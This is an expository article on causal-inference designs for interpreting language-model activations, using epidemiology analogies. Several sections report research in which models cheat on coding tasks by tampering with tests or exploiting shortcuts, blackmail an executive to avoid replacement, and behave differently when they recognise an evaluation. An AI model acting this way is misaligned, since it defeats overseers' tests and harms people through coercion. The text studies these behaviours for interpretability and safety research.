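Epidemiologists study sudden events with a version of this design called the case-crossover study, which compares a person's exposures just before an event with the same person's exposures in an earlier window. *Medication use and the risk of motor vehicle collision in West Virginia*, a study of older drivers, credits the design to Maclure in 1991 and notes that it controls for fixed traits such as age and sex, even when they are unmeasured.

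The best-known example is Redelmeier and Tibshirani's (1997) *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, which used the phone bills of 699 Toronto drivers who owned a mobile phone and had been in a crash that damaged property but injured nobody. Of these drivers, 170 had used the phone in the ten minutes before the crash, 37 in the same ten minutes the day before, and 13 in both windows. Like documents with a constant activation, drivers who did the same thing in both windows provide no information about the effect of a change. This leaves 157 who used the phone only before the crash and 24 who used it only the day before, a relative risk of 157/24 ≈ 6.5.

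That figure is based on the assumption that everyone was driving in the earlier window. In a pilot survey, 35% of people had not been driving then, so Redelmeier and Tibshirani divided the figure by 1.5 and reported a relative risk of 4.3, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 6.5. Similarly, an AI agent can't falsify a test result before it has run any tests, so the start of its transcript is a poor control for the moment when it falsifies one.

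Timing was a second difficulty. About 39% of the drivers phoned the emergency services after the crash, and if the recorded time of the crash was a few minutes late, such a call would seem to precede the crash and look like a cause. When sources disagreed about the time, the researchers used the earliest. They also acknowledged that stress could both prompt phone calls and impair driving. Comparing the same driver on two days controls for stable traits such as temperament, but not for stress that was present on only one of those days.

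Sibling comparisons apply the same idea to families instead of drivers. To study smoking in pregnancy, researchers can compare two children of the same mother, who smoked during one pregnancy but not the other. This removes the effect of anything about her that was the same in both pregnancies, including her genes and upbringing. But she may have stopped drinking when she stopped smoking, or been older and better off during the second pregnancy. Only mothers whose smoking changed contribute to the estimate, and they may differ from those who always smoke.

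### What the recordings show before a model cheats

Researchers can study a transcript in which a model cheats in the same way, with the cheat in place of the crash. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, because properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the readings.

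Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, follows the "desperate" direction through a coding task. The model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating. The model then used a shortcut that worked only because the test inputs shared a mathematical property. The reading fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

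The task, the instructions and the model were the same throughout, so none of them can explain the rise by itself. But the failures were also accumulating, and they may be a confounder, because they could have raised the reading and separately made cheating the only way left to pass.

Anthropic's researchers tested this by steering. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating and adding the "calm" direction reduced it. They also steered the model in a scenario where it acts as an email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72%, and steering the opposite way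 reduced it to 0%. They argue that the directions represent concepts of emotions and are not emotional states. The effect of steering on blackmail is the same under either interpretation.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared recordings with steering across many emotions. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and scored each activity by how often the model preferred it. The "blissful" reading on an activity correlated with its score at 0.71, and steering with that direction raised the score by 212 points on the Elo scale used for chess players. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74 and steering lowered the score by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the correlation in the recordings closely predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85). This comparison was between activities and not within a transcript, but observation alone would have ranked the emotions'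 effects roughly correctly.

One transcript can't show whether the reading also rises in runs where the model keeps failing but never cheats. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Breaking Bad*. They built a "task badness" direction from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They then tracked it in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on coding tasks whose tests contradict each other. They compared 48 runs in which the model cheated by tampering with the tests and 48 in which it did not. Runs without cheating have no natural end point for the comparison, so the researchers used the turn at which the typical cheating run cheated.

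Over the ten turns before the cheat, the reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In the honest runs it rose by 0.2 points, which leaves a rise of about 2.1 points that the passage of turns can't explain. A run's rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed level of the reading separated them, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which others cheated. A document constant produces this pattern, since runs have different baselines and a threshold that ignores them mixes up the baseline with the change.

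Steering again supported a causal role. On a task where the model cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction, scaled to a quarter of the activation's length, reduced cheating to 39%, while a random direction left it unchanged. On a second task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. But these doses are about ten times the natural rise. Half the dose raised cheating on the second task to 75%, so if the effect is roughly proportional, the natural rise alone would add about six percentage points. This estimate may be too low, because the natural rise appears in many layers and the researchers steered at only one. Still, the rise probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

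Of the other two models, Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on the same kind of task. In GPT-OSS-20B, on programming problems with a forbidden function that returns the answer, the reading was high throughout the runs that cheated and just as high in those that failed without cheating. A within-run comparison would find nothing, yet subtracting the direction cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. Comparisons within one document therefore miss directions that affect a behaviour without changing just before it.

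### Text that starts to repeat

Language models sometimes fall into loops, generating the same phrase again and again. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons involved in this by comparing the text before and after a loop begins. For each of four models, they collected 1,000 generated texts containing a loop and marked the position $s$ at which the phrase starts for the second time. They scored every neuron $n$ by

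$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{|X|\,r}\sum_{x \in X}\left[\sum_{m=s}^{s+r-1} f_n(x,m) - \sum_{m=s-r}^{s-1} f_n(x,m)\right],$$

where $X$ is the set of texts, $f_n(x,m)$ is the neuron's activation at position $m$ of text $x$, and $r$ is 30 tokens. Because both windows come from the same text, its topic and style cancel as far as they stay constant. This is the fixed-effects estimate for a variable that is 0 before the loop and 1 after it.

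Hiraoka and Inui then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero from the point where the loop had begun. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, more than switching off random neurons did. Adding 1.0 to the activations of the same neurons in ordinary texts produced more loops, although doing the same to random neurons also produced many. The neurons identified by the comparison therefore had some influence on looping, but most loops continued without them.

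One reason may be that loops have more than one cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares loops that follow natural text with loops induced by examples of repetition in the prompt, and finds that several mechanisms can produce the same output. An average over 1,000 texts doesn't show which mechanism produced the loop in any one text.

### Position, carry-over and shifting meanings

In Hiraoka and Inui's comparison, the loop always comes after the ordinary text, so a neuron whose activation grows with position would also get a high score. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) shows that position can also mislead at the level of a single token. In sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", some features seemed to respond to the pronoun "I". When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence, the same features became active on the number, which showed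 that they were responding to whichever token came first.

The usual remedy is to add a constant $\gamma_t$ for each position:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta a_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Estimating the effect of position requires other documents that reach the same position without the event, such as texts of the same length that never loop. The honest runs in the cheating study can be used this way. Correcting for position with such documents assumes that it has the same effect in every document, which is doubtful if some transcripts fill up with error messages and others with working code.

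Earlier text also affects later activations, so the two windows are not separate. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model two messages from a married person, one saying that things had been really hard lately and the other that they had been really good, and both continuing with identical words about an anniversary party. The "happy" readings on those identical words were nearly the same in the early layers but differed in the late layers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this more generally and finds that the signal along a feature's direction persists after the token that activated the feature, and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled text.

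In a case-crossover study, the exposure must vary over time and have no lasting or cumulative effect, according to *Risk Factors for Road-Traffic Injuries Associated with E-Bike*, which uses the design. A phone call roughly meets this condition. In Redelmeier and Tibshirani's data, the relative risk was 4.8 for calls within five minutes of the crash and 1.3 for calls more than fifteen minutes before it. But a language model can attend to anything still in its context, so a failure at turn 3 may still affect turn 30. Leaving a gap between the windows reduces this carryover but can't guarantee that it is gone.

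A deeper problem is that a direction may not mean the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the start. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which an AI system makes unusual claims, for instance that it is conscious. By the end, the model's activations along this direction looked more "factual" for false answers about that topic than for true ones, even though another model had produced the conversation.

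For general science questions, the direction hardly changed, so a researcher who checked it only on those would have concluded that it was stable. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so $\beta$ may change as the text goes on.

### When the outcome comes first

A model's output becomes its input, so a behaviour can change later activations. This can make a within-document comparison show an effect with the wrong sign. Suppose every reply has two sentences, and the model hedges each one independently with probability one half. A feature that affects nothing is off in the first sentence, and is on in the second exactly when the first was hedged. In replies where the feature turns on, the first sentence is always hedged and the second is hedged half the time, so the comparison makes the feature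 appear to reduce hedging.

The feature changes only in replies whose first sentence is hedged. In half of these, the second sentence is also hedged, and in the other half hedging goes from 1 to 0. The average change is −0.5, so the fixed-effects estimate is that the feature cuts hedging by 50 percentage points. A pooled comparison of second sentences alone would correctly show no effect. The fixed-effects estimate is wrong because the first hedge both switches the feature on and raises the baseline for measuring the change.

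A safer analysis uses only activations from before the behaviour first occurs. Even then, the decision may come before the action that the researcher has marked. In the summing task, the "desperate" reading spiked while the model was reasoning about the shortcut, so the text about cheating could have caused the spike. This objection applies less to the gradual rise over earlier failures. In Qwen, the cheating and honest runs separated about five turns before the first edit to a test, but a researcher would still need to check whether the model had already started discussing such an edit.

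### Noisy readings and neighbouring tokens

A recorded activation is exact, but it may be a noisy measure of the slower-changing state a researcher wants to follow. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to the reasoning of seven models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. The probe's estimated probability changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A probe that used only the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 92.5% for one that took the maximum over the reasoning.

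Noise does more damage within documents than between them. If the state varies within documents with variance $\sigma_w^2$ and the readings add independent noise with variance $\sigma_u^2$, the estimated slope shrinks towards

$$\beta\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_u^2}.$$

In a large collection of documents like A and B, noise with a variance of 1 would reduce the within-document slope from 1 to 0.5. The pooled slope would shrink by less than a fifth, because the noise would hardly affect the large difference between the documents. A weak within-document result may therefore mean that the comparison has removed the confounder, or that mostly noise is left.

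Averaging over several tokens helps, but a before-and-after comparison needs windows that don't overlap, such as Hiraoka and Inui's 30 tokens on each side. Chrabąszcz and colleagues follow a probe over time by taking the maximum of each dimension over all tokens so far. That gives a stable curve for prediction, but a reading taken after an event is still computed partly from the tokens before it.

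The curves also suggest which signals a within-transcript comparison would remove. For mathematical errors, prediction was nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end, so the probe may largely be detecting the problem's difficulty, which is constant within a transcript. Predictions of harmful answers improved gradually as the reasoning went on, so more of that signal may come from something that changes within the transcript.

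Finally, neighbouring tokens are far from independent observations. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation, and that the correlation between nearby activations varies with their position in the text. Subtracting the document's mean doesn't remove the dependence between tokens, so uncertainty should be calculated from the number of documents, not the number of tokens. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did this by resampling whole transcripts, so their AUROC of 0.77 is based on 96 runs. Those runs come from only one or two coding tasks, and longer transcripts of the same tasks would not show whether the reading also rises before the model cheats on other tasks.

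## How far do matched pairs isolate one property?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and several groups have looked for it in activations. Whether a prompt is a test is usually fixed for the whole transcript, so within-document contrasts can't show how a model represents it. Researchers have to compare test prompts with other prompts, and any other difference between them can look like awareness.

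### What the subtraction removes

The usual method starts from $n$ pairs of prompts. In each pair, $x_i^+$ has the property and $x_i^-$ lacks it. With $h(x)$ for the activation at a chosen layer and token, the difference-in-means direction is

$$v = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big], \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

and the score of a new prompt is its projection $h(x)\cdot\hat v$. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 constructed pairs. One prompt might contain "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and its partner "You are talking to a real user:", while the task, style and length stay the same.

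To see what cancels, split each activation into three parts:

$$h(x_i^{\pm}) = s_i + p^{\pm} + e_i^{\pm}.$$

Here $s_i$ is what the two members of pair $i$ share, such as the task. The part $p^+$ or $p^-$ is common to all prompts on one side, and $e_i^{\pm}$ is peculiar to a single prompt. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$v = (p^+ - p^-) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i^+ - e_i^-).$$

The shared part cancels even with one pair, and the peculiarities average out as pairs accumulate. But $p^+ - p^-$ contains everything that differs between the two sides in every pair, including the word "evaluator" and any formality that comes with it. Adding pairs with the same wording only makes the estimate of this mixture more precise. The split also assumes that the activation is the sum of its parts. If the word "evaluator" changes the activation more in a maths problem than in a request for a poem,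 $v$ is an average over the tasks in the pairs.

Subtraction can uncover information that is otherwise very hard to read. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made ten copies of each of many word problems, changing only the last digit of one number, and subtracted each group's average activation from the activation for each copy. A probe identified the digit from what remained at the end of the prompt with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth, where chance is 0.10. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, reached only 0.12 to 0.27, and no more than 0.52 after 45,000 training questions. The activations contained the digit, but its effect on them was small compared with that of the other differences between word problems.

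The same sensitivity makes a positive result easy to get. A colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a trace that the method read almost perfectly. Nearly any edit changes later activations, and an edit may change more than the researcher intended, as Nik Khah's one-word edits did.

Some designs reverse roles within the pair to guard against a probe that relies on a constant feature. In *Before the Choice* (2026), one version of a task has two states on a path not taken. The first leads towards a reward and the second to a dead end. The other version swaps where they lead but keeps the labels and the chosen action the same, so a probe that always favours the first state gets one version right and the other wrong.

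### Matching texts that nobody wrote as pairs

With found texts, researchers have to look for cases that are alike in the traits they can measure. Exact matching works for one or two coarse traits, such as language and topic. For a trait like length, researchers can match whole groups. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, wanted to compare benchmark questions with requests to a chatbot, but the median question had 248 characters and the median request 113. Devbunova sorted the prompts into 30 bins by length and drew as many requests as questions from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. This method, called histogram matching, gives the two groups nearly the same distribution of lengths, although it doesn't pair individual prompts.

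Bins run out quickly as traits are added. Ten traits with three levels each make 59,049 combinations, most of which would be empty. The propensity score reduces all the traits $X$ to one number, the probability that a case with those traits is treated:

$$e(X) = P(D = 1 \mid X).$$

Among cases with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of traits. If the traits include every confounder and the groups overlap, matching on the score is therefore enough, a result that *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) credits to Rosenbaum and Rubin in 1983. The same paper gives the matching estimator as

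$$\hat\tau = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2D_i - 1)\Big(Y_i - \frac1K\sum_{j\in\mathcal M_K(i)}Y_j\Big),$$

where $\mathcal M_K(i)$ holds the $K$ cases from the other group whose scores are closest to that of case $i$. The factor $2D_i-1$ is $+1$ for treated cases and $-1$ for the rest, so every term is a treated outcome minus an untreated one. In a study of activations, $D_i$ could record whether a text is a test and $Y_i$ its projection on a feature.

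Two texts with the same score may still look different, one long and informal and the other short and formal. Matching balances traits only on average, so researchers need to check the balance afterwards. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of chatbot users, estimated scores with a logistic regression and grouped users with similar scores into strata. It then compared users whose language showed signs of delusion with users in the same stratum whose language did not, and checked the balance with standardised differences in their other traits. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (2025), which reviews studies of medical records, describes another option called a caliper, which limits how far apart two matched scores may be. A caliper avoids poor matches by discarding cases, so the estimate describes only the cases that remain.

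Matching can fail completely when the groups barely overlap. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines datasets in which annotators chose the better of two descriptions of emotions. In the first release, all 574 pairs compared text from one generator with text from another, and only one pair had texts of similar length. The data therefore can't separate a preference for a generator from a preference for a length. A later release had 310 pairs of texts that differed in length by less than 15%, but as the paper notes, the texts in these pairs can still differ in meaning.

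### Crossing format with context

Devbunova's two groups were similar in length, but one consisted of multiple-choice questions and maths problems in fixed templates and the other of free-form requests, so a probe could tell them apart by layout alone. Devbunova therefore added the two missing combinations, creating a crossed design in which format and context vary independently. The ordinary requests in benchmark format were chat requests rewritten by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The stand-in for free-form test material was the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark.

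The table shows the share of prompts that two probes at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B each labelled "evaluation". The first probe was trained only on the original contrast between benchmark questions and chat requests, and the second was trained on all four groups.

| Prompts | Context | Format | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
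| Opening lines of test dialogues | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe classifies by format rather than context, which can happen even if the activations contain both. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for a test and 0 otherwise, and its second is 4 for benchmark format and 0 otherwise. The difference in means between benchmark questions and chat requests is $(1,4)$. Benchmark questions score $1\times1+4\times4=17$ along this direction and chat requests score 0, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 8.5. A rewritten request, at $(0,4)$, scores 16 and is misclassified as a test. A free-form test, at $(1,0)$, scores 1 and is misclassified as ordinary use. Averaging the two test groups and the two ordinary-use groups before taking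 the difference gives the direction $(1,0)$, which classifies all four groups correctly.

Devbunova checked two other explanations for the 94.5%. When the chat requests were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with the same layout, almost none were labelled as tests, so tone was not responsible. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers, but removing these raised the share labelled as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

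Devbunova interprets the second probe's 7.2% error as a sign that it learned context. The evidence for that is weaker, because the probe could have learned to recognise the four kinds of text instead. Each group comes from its own source or rewriting process, and the test prompts were a held-out fifth of the same data. An opening line from a dialogue contains little to mark it as a test, so a perfect score on such lines suggests that the probe recognised the dataset. Neither probe labelled any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of safety-test prompts, as evaluation. Also, only the original two groups were matched for length, and the dialogue lines were shorter.

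The study used one model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking inputs. Near 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned recognising a benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose. The reasons a model states may not reflect the computation behind its answer. A probe that confuses format with context in an 8-billion-parameter model might still distinguish them better in a larger one.

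### Thirty-six framings of the same task

Constructed pairs can keep the format fixed, but the researcher still has to choose the words that present a task as a test. To measure how much that choice matters, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six introductions that do this and six that present the task as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 framings of identical task text.

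For each framing, Noël computed the difference-in-means direction in four Qwen2.5 models and tested how well it separated 400 other prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so 0.217 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.717 or 0.283. The three framings below use the same test introduction, which describes a trial that human supervisors are watching.

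| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they used the first framing, but that it shrinks if they used the third. Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies have results with opposite signs, and both results fall within the range across these framings.

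The slope is largely a property of the framing rather than noise, even though four models are few for a correlation. When Noël split the 400 test prompts into random halves, framings with a steep slope on one half tended to have one on the other, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also produced correlations of both signs, though most were positive.

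The problem lies in the framings. Two directions built from the same framing on different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, and a single task recovered nearly the whole direction. The formula predicts this when the shared part $s_i$ cancels. Two directions from different framings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The introductions differ in more than whether they announce a test. For example, one mentions privacy and another describes an unfinished job. These differences remain in $p^+ - p^-$ however many tasks the researcher adds.

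### Why more test prompts do not help

Noël analyses this with generalizability theory, a framework that the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational and psychological tests. An essay mark depends on the student, but also on the question and the examiner. The theory calls such conditions of measurement facets and estimates how much variance each contributes. Here the models take the place of the students, and the framings and test prompts are the facets. If a study ranks models by their average score over $k$ framings and $n$ sets of test prompts, the reliability of the ranking is

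$$R = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{error}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mf}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{kn}.$$

The variance $\sigma_m^2$ measures how much the models really differ. The interaction $\sigma_{mf}^2$ measures how much those differences depend on the framing, $\sigma_{mp}^2$ does the same for sets of test prompts, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the remaining variance. A framing that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect the ranking, so there is no term for it.

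The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one framing and one set of test prompts, the reliability was 0.018, where 1 means a perfectly repeatable ranking. Increasing $n$ shrinks the last two terms of the error but not $\sigma_{mf}^2$, which was about 47 times as large as $\sigma_m^2$. With a single framing, even unlimited test prompts could therefore raise the reliability only to about $1/(1+47)\approx0.021$. Unlimited framings with the study's four sets of test prompts would raise it to 0.541.

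Noël estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about nine framings. That estimate assumes the models differ as much as published scores suggest, a range of 0.102. After averaging over framings, the range was only 0.023. For OLMo-2, where Noël used the measured differences between models, the estimate was ten framings. These estimates are rough because each family supplied only four to six models, and reliability with one framing ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. One person also invented all 36 framings, so they are not a random sample of what researchers write.

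Besides framing, a published description can leave details of the calculation undisclosed, such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. Noël also tried 12 versions of the calculation that differed in such details but all fit a published description. The choice among them was the largest single source of variance in that analysis, at 27.5%.

### Stimuli as a sample

Psychologists have had this problem with the words they use in experiments. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) argued that an analysis has to allow for differences among the words as well as among the participants. Suppose people recognise ten chosen nouns faster than ten chosen verbs. Testing another thousand people makes the result more certain for those twenty words, but it doesn't show that people recognise nouns in general faster. Wolsiefer points out that if an analysis of an implicit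 attitude test ignores the variation among stimuli, its results apply only to new participants who see the same stimuli.

In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for variation among participants or among words, but not both, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) recommends mixed models, which estimate both kinds of variation together.

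The same approach works for pairs of prompts. Let $d_{iw}$ be the difference between the two members of a pair, measured on task $i$ with framing $w$, and write

$$d_{iw} = \delta + a_w + b_i + \varepsilon_{iw},$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference that the researcher wants, and $a_w$ and $b_i$ are the peculiarities of the framing and the task. If the study crosses $k$ framings with $n$ tasks, the average of all the differences has variance

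$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{kn}.$$

With one framing, the first term stays at $\sigma_a^2$ no matter how many tasks there are. An error estimate based only on the number of tasks will therefore be too small.

### Properties that always change together

Averaging over framings works because the unwanted differences vary from one framing to the next. If one of them accompanies the property in every pair, averaging can't remove it. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, set out conditions under which paired data are enough to recover separate properties. They assume that activations encode properties linearly, $h = Ac$, where $c$ lists the strength of each property and each column of $A$ is the direction for one of them. The difference between the members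 of a pair is then

$$\Delta h = A\,\Delta c = A_V\,\Delta c_V,$$

where $V$ is the set of properties that change in at least some pairs. All other properties cancel.

Nobody needs to label which properties changed in which pair. Their example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", in which three properties differ and two stay the same. They train a sparse autoencoder on such differences, so that it explains each one with as few changes as possible. It recovers the individual directions, up to their order and scale, if the pairs are varied enough. For every property $k$ in $V$, the pairs in which $k$ stays fixed must between them include changes in all the others:

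$$\bigcup_{S:\,k\notin S} S = V\setminus\{k\},$$

where each $S$ is a set of properties that change together in some pair.

Format and context show why the condition matters. If their directions are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and both change by the same amount $t$ in every pair, every difference equals $t(a_1+a_2)$ and the data contain only the sum. Devbunova trained the first probe on a contrast of this kind. The crossed design includes pairs that differ only in format and pairs that differ only in context, so it meets the condition for format and context, but not for context and data source, which still change together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic in their position paper on causality. If natural texts always change both at once, the method finds neither separately.

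The guarantee depends on the linear encoding and on the varied properties having distinct directions. As stated, it also requires changes that vary continuously in size, which rules out strict yes-or-no properties. Researchers can check the variety condition only for properties they have thought of, so they can't use the theorem to certify that a set of pairs isolates evaluation awareness.

### Sixteen matched pairs, tested on unmatched prompts

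Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs avoid Devbunova's main problem because the two members of each pair match in style, length and topic. The researchers tested the resulting direction on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 100 user conversations and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, and random directions did not account for this. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction pointed the wrong way there.

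They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction derived from matched pairs. That is reasonable for how the direction was constructed, but they acknowledge that the test prompts differ in topic, style and length. If the direction encodes even a little formality, that could help it separate benchmark prompts from users' messages. All the pairs also come from one earlier study, so Noël's objection applies to them.

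Noël examined a different test set, used in several earlier studies, and found that a classifier could separate its two classes from word counts alone with an AUROC of 0.993. On such a set, even a meaningless direction can score well. Noël built some by flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random,

$$v_{\text{null}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big], \qquad r_i \in \{-1,+1\},$$

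which keeps the prompts and the method but destroys the link to the property. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, the average score of these directions was 70% to 116% of the published value for the real one. Anyone with a set of pairs can run this check at little cost, and it would be a useful addition to the random directions that Heidari and colleagues tried.

### Whether the model uses the difference

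Like the sentences about the nurse and the man, these pairs don't show whether the model uses the activations that change. Shalev Merin found a position where an unstated answer step was easy to read from the activation, yet replacing the whole activation had no effect on the output. A direction that separates two groups of prompts also may not track what the model does on a particular prompt.

Heidari and colleagues compared each prompt's score with how clearly the model's output showed awareness of a test, as judged by another language model. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was lower than the highest for random directions. At least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation for the scores to correlate with. Yet steering towards the evaluation side made three of the four models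 tested mention evaluation more, by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

A more direct test requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model believed it was being evaluated. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it held this belief, and not to mention the belief in its reasoning. They then built directions from four sets of pairs, two of which came from the same study as Heidari and colleagues' pairs, and used the directions to predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. For each set, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was between 0.45 and 0.56, which is close to chance. One direction reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but the opening word of the prompt predicted the sign even better on that benchmark.

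Steering with that same direction changed how often the model produced the sign. On HarmBench, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers without steering, 40.8% when the researchers pushed the activations towards evaluation, and 0.2% when they pushed them towards deployment. So adding the direction at a chosen strength can influence the behaviour, even though its natural variation across prompts barely predicts when the behaviour occurs.

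The sign is an imperfect label because it correlated with the base model's remarks that a prompt looked like an exam question, but not with its remarks that somebody might be testing its intentions. Some of the failure may therefore have occurred because the pairs describe an explicit announcement of an evaluator, while this model had learned to flag something different.

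## Can an arbitrary cutoff or a random draw stand in for an experiment?

Matching makes two groups alike only in the ways a researcher has thought of. A sharp cutoff can do better because it assigns different treatments to nearly identical cases. A random draw can also do better because it assigns treatment without regard to anything else about the case. Language models involve both cutoffs and random draws, since their vocabularies stop at an arbitrary size and they usually pick the next token at random.

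### Just above and just below the line

In 1960 the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell studied whether merit awards affected students' later careers, including their aspirations and whether they went on to postgraduate study. Award winners had higher test scores, so comparing all winners with all other students would have mixed the effect of the award with the effect of ability. Because the awards went to everyone whose score reached a fixed cutoff, the two psychologists compared students who had just reached it with students who had just missed it. Researchers now call this design regression discontinuity.

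Lee and Lemieux (2010), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, write the simplest form of the analysis as

$$Y = \alpha + \tau D + \beta X + \varepsilon, \qquad D = 1 \text{ if } X \ge c, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The score $X$ is the running variable, $c$ is the cutoff, and $\tau$ is the jump in the outcome at the cutoff. The estimand doesn't depend on the straight line:

$$\tau(c) = \lim_{x \downarrow c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = c\big].$$

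The second equality requires the continuity assumption that neither average potential outcome jumps at $c$. Ability can rise however steeply with the score, provided that it rises smoothly.

This design does not require overlap, the condition that fails when a researcher adjusts for a whole layer of activations. At any given score, either everyone receives the award or no one does. Researchers instead rely on continuity, which lets them extend the trend on each side up to the cutoff. The resulting estimate applies only to cases at the cutoff.

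Lee and Lemieux argue that continuity is plausible because students can raise their scores by working harder but can't control them exactly. Luck on the day then decides who lands just above the cutoff and who lands just below, much as a coin flip would. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) points out that most analyses use this argument only as motivation and rely on smoothness for the calculation. It proposes an estimator that uses the noise in the scores directly. The difference matters for neural networks because a network processing a fixed prompt has no such noise.

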